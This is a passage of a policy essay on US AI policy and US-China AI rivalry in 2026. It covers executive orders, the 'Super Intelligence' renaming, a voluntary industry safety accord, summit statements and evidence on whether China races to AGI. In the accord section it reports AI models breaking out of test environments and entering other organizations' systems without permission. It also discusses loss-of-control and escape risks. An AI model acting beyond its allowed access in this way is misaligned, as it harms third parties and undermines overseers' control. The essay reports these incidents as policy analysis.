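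Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" but feared that the NSA's discretion would let officials "weaponize" it against companies they were fighting with, such as Anthropic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

The table applies the five claims to the order, the Pentagon strategy and the 2025 Action Plan.

| | Action Plan | Pentagon strategy | Executive Order 14409 |
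|---|---|---|---|
| American leadership | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Race with China | Yes | A race, with unnamed adversaries | No; unnamed adversaries might steal American technology |
| AGI is the object, and near | No | No | No |
| Decisive advantage | Benefits go to the largest "ecosystem" | Goes to whoever adopts AI fastest | No |
| Loss of control or catastrophe | Weapons and hacking; "unforeseen risks" | Accepts "imperfect alignment" | Hacking |

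The order has less race language than the Action Plan and covers fewer dangers. The plan had called for testing whether models could help with hacking or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Biden's 2023 order had also covered the danger of models evading human control. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. Trump's policy changed because of the danger of what people might do with AI, which is the part of the fifth claim closest to ordinary national security.

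But the order is more exact about which models it covers. Trump set the threshold by a model's abilities, as Sam Altman had preferred in 2023, rather than by compute, as Biden had.

On June 5 Trump also issued a memorandum on speeding up the use of AI in national security. It requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. If Hegseth was writing about models in January, that is a higher standard than the one he set.

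### The order to Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied to foreigners living in the United States, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied. By mid-July the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

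Ten days after Trump promised that review would be voluntary, officials used a different law to take a model off the market. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The decision is hard to reconcile with a race for market share, because it cut off the foreign customers that America was supposed to be winning. It suggests that some officials feared the models' abilities enough to give up those customers. However, the administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which may have affected how it treated the company.

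### The Beijing summit

Trump had met Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May, a week before he postponed the order. Bessent spoke there about a protocol to keep powerful models from criminals and other non-state groups. On the flight home, Trump said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to the Senate Democrats' transcript *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). When a reporter asked what kind, he said "the standard guardrails", and he answered "Could be" when asked whether they would cover biological, nuclear and cyber risks.

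The two governments described the result of the summit differently. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but doesn't mention AI. On May 19 China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* the week after the summit. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls at their meeting, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang had joined the trip. CSIS saw little sign of progress on the main disputes.

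Mythos made US-China talks on AI more urgent but harder. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026) calls its announcement the turning point for reviving them. But Anthropic had given no Chinese institution access, and Dario Amodei had refused a request from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted technical experts to exchange methods for testing and controlling models, without bargaining over limits on AI or chip sales. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official quoted in the paper, wanted an agreement to place "some constraints" on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. An exchange of methods would be easier to start because neither country would have to trust the other to slow down, but for the same reason it would do little to slow a race.

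## September to December 2026: "Super Intelligence" and talks with China

On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026) and said that whoever wins AI wins. By the end of November he had renamed the technology "Super Intelligence", signed a safety accord with six AI companies, and announced that he and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for "joint guardrails".

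Trump's September remark sounds like the fourth claim, that the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage. But he didn't explain what winning AI would involve, so both Leopold Aschenbrenner and David Sacks, whose idea of winning was 80 percent of the world market, could have agreed with him.

### The renaming order

Trump proposed the new name in a speech to the UN General Assembly about a week before he made it official, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (Newsroom America, 2026) instead mentions a poll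 on X whose options included "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". Neither account suggests that Trump chose the name because his advisers had concluded that AI was about to surpass people.

On September 29 he signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and says the government "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The rule covers letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes. Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts, grants or other documents.

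The new name did not change the legal definition. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that Super Intelligence means whatever an existing federal statute defines as artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people set. An email spam filter would seem to qualify. Nearly everything the government now calls Super Intelligence therefore falls well short of superintelligence in the usual sense.

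Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, along with any changes to the existing definition of AI. It is unclear whether Kratsios met the November 28 deadline. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), from Inside the Suits, a site that tracks official promises, still listed the proposal as pending on November 8. On December 6, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the old statutory definition as the meaning of the term. Kratsios could have submitted a draft without anyone outside the government knowing, because reports differ on whether it was due to Congress or to the president.

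Kratsios's definition of Super Intelligence could matter more than the name. Wiley expects any change to affect the laws behind federal AI research and standards, including the CHIPS and Science Act. If he limited the term to systems that outperform people, and Congress replaced the old definition with his, those laws might no longer cover ordinary AI. If he copied the old wording, only the name would change.

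### Label or claim?

The order legally defines Super Intelligence as all AI, but the reasons that Giella quotes describe it as something AI is becoming. Trump wrote that today's frontier systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", and that as they improve they represent "a new era". That description is a claim about capability, though Trump set no standard that a system would have to meet.

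Those reasons include the first of the five claims, since Trump credits the technology to "American innovators". They don't mention China, a race, a decisive advantage or loss of control. The name sounds like the third claim, with superintelligence as the goal of the race, but Trump applied it to software that agencies have been running for years. Taken literally, the name would mean that superintelligence already exists, so there could be no race to reach it first.

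"Super Intelligence" is therefore best read as a label, and to some extent as a test of loyalty. Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". On October 27 he asked when *The Wall Street Journal* would switch, and promised that the government would soon be "officially BANNING the term". Elon Musk and Michael Dell adopted the new name within three days of the order, though they had no obligation to use it.

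Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, saw the new term more favorably, telling Giella that it acknowledges where the technology is already heading. That would be a reasonable defense of using the name for the most advanced systems, but it doesn't explain why the government should use it for all AI systems.

The label also makes it harder to talk about actual superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon and that people would struggle to control systems a thousand times smarter than themselves. A federal official who agreed with him would have to explain that the warning was not about the "Super Intelligence" in the agency's own reports. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey advises companies to prepare for two vocabularies that may or may not refer to the same systems.

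Foreign governments could misread the name too. A promise to lead the world in Super Intelligence sounds like a commitment to the national program that the US-China commission recommended in 2024 and Congress never created. Chinese officials presumably know about the renaming, so the risk of a serious misunderstanding is probably small. Because of the renaming, a sudden increase in federal references to "super intelligence" after September 2026 is not evidence that officials expected superintelligence.

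### How agencies used it

Trump set no date for agencies to switch, and they moved at different speeds. On October 2 the government's AI.gov website used "AI" 45 times and "Super Intelligence" not at all, according to Inside the Suits. By October 29 the site was branded SI.gov and no longer used "AI". The White House had switched sooner, in its fact sheet on the order, which even referred to the Biden administration's "SI policies".

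On October 20, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported on a cable that extended the change to diplomats' emails, speeches and official titles. The department kept the old term in legal language and historical records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention facilities. The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms.

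Other officials and agencies made mistakes with the new terminology. Newsroom America reports that the Pentagon announced a project using the old terminology the day after the order, and that its head, Pete Hegseth, said "AI" in an interview on October 3. The Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word, the spelling researchers use for the hypothetical technology.

By December Giella found that agencies were mostly complying but still mixing "Super Intelligence" with "AI". A State Department page called a supply-chain initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and later used "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects listed for one of its offices had "AI" in their names. Giella's article seems to misattribute guidance on corporate compliance to a White House task force. The Justice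 Department's Super Intelligence task force issued it.

Some politicians refused to adopt the new term. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, objected that the term should keep its earlier meaning. He predicted that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model that was near or had reached actual superintelligence.

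### The accord

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump met AI executives at the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

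1. Controls inside the company monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure its models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does its own assessment.
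4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

The part about unintended hacking responded to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

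These incidents bring the accord closer to the fifth claim than Executive Order 14409 was. The order was mainly about people using AI to break into computers, while the accord also covers models that break in when nobody intended it, which is a small-scale version of loss of control. The accord uses "alignment" in the researchers' sense and treats it as something for companies to monitor, whereas in January Hegseth had seemed willing to accept "imperfect alignment".

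The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The auditors report to each company's board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so they will help write the standards that apply to them. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would have made the government responsible for the testing.

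The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to put such measures into law. Amodei, who had been arguing for slower development at the frontier, told reporters that the agreement was only "a start". Sacks, who was still advising Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Vice President JD Vance welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord could therefore become a first step towards regulation or a reason not to regulate, probably depending on whether another serious incident happens while it is in force.

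### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on Truth Social, to be led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) also names Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

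The Super Intelligence Force's main job is to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as Trump put it (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Trump added that the group would protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. It would also deal with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and the operators of critical infrastructure on the government's behalf.

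Putting the director of national intelligence in charge suggests that Trump saw AI as a security matter, but it is less clear which threat he had in mind. The director could be watching Chinese laboratories, American models that hack, or both. The other members' jobs don't suggest a single purpose. Ferguson's agency polices unfair business practices and competition, Michael works on military technology, and Kupor's office hires federal staff.

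Trump's announcement makes the first claim, about leadership, but contains no plan to build superintelligence. He said AI might be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. Both spread around the world and made many countries richer, so the comparison fits a general-purpose technology better than a weapon that only one country owns.

### From Washington's announcements to Shenzhen

Only China announced a dialogue on AI after the Beijing summit in May. After another summit in September, the United States announced one too, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

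The channel is the more practical of the two. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might suspect an American attack. A warning from Washington that an AI company had lost control of a test could prevent retaliation. For similar reasons, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND had recommended exchanging information about AI accidents. But the channel would help only if Washington admitted the accident and Chinese officials believed the admission.

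Around the same time, the administration was resisting anything more ambitious than a dialogue and an incident channel. According to Wiley, Kratsios told the UN Security Council on September 23 that governments should avoid creating international structures that could constrain innovation. He promoted American technology and mentioned American work on testing models, coordinating cyber defense and pursuing criminals who use AI. A dialogue and an incident channel fit this position because neither gives anyone the power to restrict an American company.

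On November 6 Trump recorded an interview with *60 Minutes*, which CBS broadcast two days later. He called Xi "all in to SI", and said he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country "in a deep second position". In a Truth Social post the same day, he said he was 100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence and promised to work with states that wanted to become rich from it.

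Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. The accounts that followed overlap without matching:

| Who | What they said the leaders agreed | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | None given |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Not in any written statement released after the talks |
| China's government | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | A general principle |

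The first and third accounts come from Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), and the second from Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

Bessent's version would be the most important if both governments followed it. It goes much further than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, since it covers every military decision in which AI is used. However, "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision but may have little control over it. Such approval might satisfy Bessent's rule without changing Hegseth's plans for AI agents in targeting.

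The Chinese wording is broader still, covering civilian as well as military AI, and could refer to anything from a chatbot to a superintelligence. Voice of America, which the US government funds, said the agreement was about "military SI". Under the renaming order, the term means any AI that armed forces use, but a reader who didn't know about the order might picture superintelligent weapons.

Without a shared text, it is hard to say that either country has accepted an obligation. The two governments may have written something down that they haven't released, or left the details to the dialogue they announced in September. Leaders often state a principle first and have officials negotiate the terms. But because there are three descriptions of the conversation, each government could later choose the one that commits it to the least.

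On November 19, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, then said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The word "robust" leaves room for weaker regulation.

### Had the race framing softened?

Trump's position had arguably changed. In under eight weeks he went from calling the danger a hoax to accepting guardrails. In May he had talked only of "possibly working together" with Xi, but by November he said they had agreed that joint guardrails were necessary. According to Giella, on December 4 he defended the name "Super Intelligence" as more accurate, but added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

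The incident channel supports this interpretation better than the remarks do. If the government expected whichever country reached AGI first to dominate the other, it would be reluctant to tell China about failures in its most advanced systems, because the reports would show how capable those systems were. Trump's phrase about a "deep second position" also fits poorly with a winner-takes-all race, in which a close second would be as bad as a distant one. But he said it offhand in an interview and may have meant only that he wanted to stay ahead.

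The other interpretation is that officials had learned to talk about danger without giving up the race. Trump accepted guardrails on the condition that the country didn't lose its position, so the race still determined how much caution was acceptable. The companies' commitments were voluntary, and the Super Intelligence Force's first task was leadership. Huang, sitting next to Trump at the signing of the accord, said that "safety is how trust is earned". That makes safety a way of winning customers, which suits a race for market share. According to the Congressional Research Service, the June order had already treated AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

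Even the talks with Xi fit this second interpretation. A guardrail that binds both countries doesn't change who is ahead, so someone determined to win can accept it. Trump's condition makes sense in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, where holding back is worthwhile only if the rival does the same. The condition gives him a reason to negotiate seriously, but it also means he could drop the guardrails as soon as he suspected China of cheating. With no written agreement, such suspicions would be hard to settle.

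The second interpretation explains more of what the government did that autumn. After Trump called the fears a hoax, the talk turned to careful management, but he didn't require any American AI company to do anything it hadn't agreed to. The incident channel is the best evidence against this interpretation, though its importance will depend on whether anyone uses it. The clearest case of the administration putting concern about danger ahead of market share was the June restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, three months before the hoax remark.

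## Whether China was racing to AGI

The race framing assumes that another country is also racing. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a discussion of AI in US-China relations, includes clips of two members of Trump's cabinet. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Scott Bessent said that China was second and "trailing substantially". Neither man said in the clips what China was trying to build.

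Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country is racing to AGI only if its decisions about frontier AI come mainly from the wish to reach AGI first. A country can want AGI and compete hard over AI without meeting this definition. If China's leaders were racing in this sense, they would probably have named AGI as a national goal, because officials and companies across the country would have to act on it. They would also have spent heavily on AGI, gathered the best chips into a few very large clusters, and stopped Chinese companies from giving away their best models. The ambitions of company founders are weaker evidence, because founders don't control the state's money or chips.

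### What Beijing said it wanted

China's leaders had wanted to lead in AI since their 2017 plan, but the Politburo, a body of the Communist Party's top officials, first used a term for AGI in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, published in April 2025, examines that statement in a staged debate between a believer in the view that China was racing to AGI and a skeptic. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", as opposed to a system that does one job. A couple of months after the Politburo's statement, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained the term in the second sense and said the technology was in its early stages. The industry ministry included the term in a funding round, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse, but the projects it described were data centers with 1,024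 chips, when American developers were building clusters of 100,000.

Later plans were no more ambitious about AGI. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the most comprehensive blueprint for China's AI strategy, is about using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, officials promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This wording suggests they had not yet chosen a path, as they probably would have if the government had decided on a crash program.

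Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party treats AI as a tool, and that its leaders ask what it can do for their economic, political and social goals in five years' time. He worried that the longer American officials repeated the story of a race to AGI, the less their picture of China would match its real priorities.

Chinese leaders' use of the ambiguous term doesn't show what they meant, since a leader who did mean AGI would use the same words. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes a Shanghai "AGI Bar" whose owners joke that it is all about bubbles. She suggests that anyone wondering how seriously China takes AGI should first ask what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

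In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke reported in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. The advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards it but probably not enough.

### Money, chips and open models

The spending figures that ChinaTalk collected in April 2025 also favor the skeptic.

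| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Company investment in computing | Alibaba: about $17.5 billion a year for three years | In 2024, Amazon $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion, Google $52.6 billion |
| Large companies' stakes in AI developers | Moonshot AI: $1 billion from Alibaba; Zhipu: $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent | OpenAI: about $14 billion from Microsoft |
| Value of leading developers | DeepSeek: $1 billion to $10 billion, by one estimate | OpenAI: $300 billion; Anthropic: $61.5 billion |
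| Clusters of 100,000 chips | None under construction | Several developers building them |

China might have spent less because American export controls left it with fewer good chips to buy. ChinaTalk's skeptic answers that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024 alone, enough for several very large clusters, but scattered them among small data centers that often stood partly idle. That scattering is better evidence about China's intentions than its lower spending, because export controls can limit how many chips a country has but don't stop its government from putting them in one place. In May 2026, Transformer still found no concerted government effort to bring the chips together.

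China's open models are also hard to reconcile with a race for a decisive advantage. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released models that anyone could download, and the government encouraged this. If officials had thought that one of these models might soon decide the balance of power, they probably would not have let Americans download it for free. They could still keep a later, more capable model secret.

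The skeptic's argument about regulation is weaker. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for a license to offer it to the public. The skeptic takes this as a sign that the government was willing to go slowly, but Baidu could keep training better models while it waited.

China was competing over AI in other ways. Its economic planners compared the technology to the steam engine and electricity, and wanted businesses to adopt it quickly. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan described a similar race in 2025, won by the country whose AI the most people use. On this point the Trump administration probably understood Chinese policy better than people who warned of a Chinese AGI program.

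### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh made a fuller case in a book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes at length. He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost all the people promoting the stronger versions of the US-China story were in the West. The actual race to AGI was mostly between American companies. Many of the people telling the story stood to gain from it, for instance through investment or looser regulation.

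He still thought it plausible that AI would eventually give whoever was ahead a decisive and lasting advantage, which was the fear behind the story. He also worried that officials who expected superintelligence and officials who thought it was fantasy would misjudge one another. He suggested that mutual assured destruction might not have worked if decision makers had had vastly different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do.

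At least on the public evidence, it is fair to call the claim that the Chinese state was racing to AGI "fiction", but the rivalry as a whole is real. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written by someone who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, accepts that the competition and its risks are real but criticizes the race narrative as incomplete.

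Many of the sources on this side are not independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research paper behind Transformer's article, and both Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Rendall and colleagues cite him on China's intentions. ChinaTalk is a useful check because it presented the believer's arguments at length before concluding that the skeptic had the stronger case, but it warned that the debate reflected the situation in early 2025.

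### The case for a Chinese race

Chinese founders talk about AGI much as American ones do. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the company's ultimate goal, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. But Robin Li of Baidu said that the best AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

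By late 2026 some of these companies were discussing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies had come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, they had a commercial reason to build AGI quickly but less reason to think that the first to build it would dominate everyone else.

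The state was also giving the industry more support. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping within weeks of DeepSeek's success. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI over five years, and its chairman called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". The following month Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong" and was a "commanding height" in great power competition. There were also signs of secrecy. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Chinese AI leaders had been warned to avoid traveling to the United States because Chinese officials feared they might give away confidential information or become bargaining chips.

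*AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, treats the contest between the United States and China as a real and "barely controlled" race, alongside another between companies. The evidence supports a serious contest over AI but is less persuasive about a race to AGI, because the bank's money was also for robots, biomanufacturing and new materials, and a government could warn its experts about travel simply to protect trade secrets.

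A secret program is harder to rule out, since public plans would not mention it, and American intelligence agencies may know of something that scholars don't. But if AGI requires giant new clusters, the Chinese government would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them, and the buildings could show up in satellite images.

Mistakes about a rival's program have done harm before. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project to beat Germany to the atomic bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that any American AGI project spend heavily on intelligence about China, because leaders who wrongly believe they are in a close race may take risks that end in catastrophe. It adds that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI progress.

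### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay that warned more strongly of AI's dangers than most official American documents did. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected, and might even threaten human survival. The essay called for keeping AI under human control at all times. The journal repeated the warning in a shorter article on its website on November 27.

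According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers interpreted the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. Others may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

Of the five claims, Qing Yuan accepted the one about catastrophe but not the one about a race to AGI. The essay doesn't mention AGI by name or say that China must reach it first. It blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls and exclusive clubs, which it says have damaged the trust needed for joint risk assessment and limits on military AI. It recommends cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and doesn't ask developers to slow down.

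There are two reasons to be cautious about the essay. Someone who takes an intelligence explosion seriously presumably thinks that extremely powerful AI is possible, and could later decide that China needs it first. The essay also came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so the party may have been preparing for the talks, in which China had an interest in getting export controls lifted. It appeared seven weeks after Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" but doesn't mention the new name, so it isn't evidence that Chinese officials took the name as a promise to build superintelligence.

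By late 2026, Thomas Mahnken's suspicion that China was not having a similar discussion about AI's risks was clearly wrong. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worried Anthropic's researchers. That month China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The governance expert Nicolas Miailhe noted in an interview with Zhang (2026), *If AI Has a 20 Percent Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?*, that the framework covers loss of control as well as malicious use.

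### Why China's intentions matter

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing:

1. It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI when competitors don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is already racing to AGI, or probably will.

The evidence about China bears on the fourth assumption. If that assumption is false, the United States has no urgent need to race, even if the other three are true. But the assumption also covers China's future behavior, so showing that China isn't racing now doesn't refute it.

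China's reaction to an American race matters even more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice, and change two of the rewards. They lower the reward from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because racing is so dangerous, and from 4 to 3 when one country races alone, because the leader might not gain a decisive advantage. Each country still gets 3 if both hold back, and a country that holds back while the other races still gets 0.

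They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers, racing is never worse than holding back. It has the same payoff if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and a better one if the rival races (1 against 0). To favor holding back, they also need to claim that racing makes a country's rival more likely to race.

Suppose China has a 20 percent chance of racing if the United States holds back, and an 80 percent chance if the United States races. Holding back then scores 2.4 on average and racing scores 1.4. If the chance is 80 percent whatever the United States does, holding back scores 0.6 and racing still scores 1.4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact scores, but the pattern shows that the disagreement is about how China would respond. Americans have a reason to hold back if they think China will follow their example, and a reason to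 race if they think China will do the same thing regardless.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing seldom say a race would be worthwhile even if it provoked China, and more often claim that China would race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is uncertain, partly because governments can use deterrence and cooperation to change a rival's plans. They decline to say what a country should do if it were certain.

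Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe three dangers that the United States would bring on itself by starting an unnecessary race:

- **Losing.** At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States.
- **War.** Each country might automate more of its military decisions, including nuclear ones, and misjudge how strong the other was. A government that feared falling permanently behind might attack first. Since Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips, a race could also make a crisis there more likely to end in war.
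- **Loss of control.** A race leaves less time for safety research and gives governments less reason to share the results. If superintelligence escaped control, neither country would win.

They found that China did "not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They doubted that the United States was consistently racing either, because Trump had allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

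Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best reply in 2024, arguing that a lead is worth having even if no rival is racing yet. China has capable developers whose founders already want AGI. If the last stage of progress is very fast, a country that waits for proof that its rival has started racing may find out too late.

This is a good argument for protecting model weights, watching Chinese laboratories closely and perhaps keeping export controls, but a much weaker one for refusing rules that would slow American developers. If China is behind and isn't racing, the United States can give up some of its lead to test its models and learn to control them. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner expected the government to use its lead this way, while the Trump administration had shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intended.

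### Could the talk produce the race?

American officials could create the race they describe if they convince Chinese leaders that AGI will decide the balance of power and that the United States means to get it first. A Chinese leader who had never worried about AGI would then have a reason to start a crash program, and Americans would see the program as proof that they had been right. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of this self-fulfilling prophecy, as did Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

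Some evidence suggests that the rhetoric has made cooperation harder. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for an AI conference in July 2025, when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes the process well. Chinese advocates faced the same objection as American ones, that their country could not be cautious while its rival was racing.

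American actions probably mattered more than words. The United States and its partners left Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes, and the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its trade blacklist. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese developers have held back an international framework for safe AI. Jin and colleagues find that the chip restrictions raised the costs and uncertainty of developing AI in China. China has put another $47 billion into its chip industry, but a government cut off from foreign chips would want to make its own whether or not it believed in AGI.

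The evidence that American talk of a race has led China to race to AGI is much weaker. After more than three years of such talk, China's government had published no crash program, had not pooled the country's chips and still let companies give their models away. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The *Qiushi* essay responds to American policy by complaining about export controls and calling for cooperation. Chinese companies have become more interested in AGI and self-improving AI, but they can see what the technology does and would probably have become interested without encouragement from Washington.

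## How much of the race framing came from AI safety arguments

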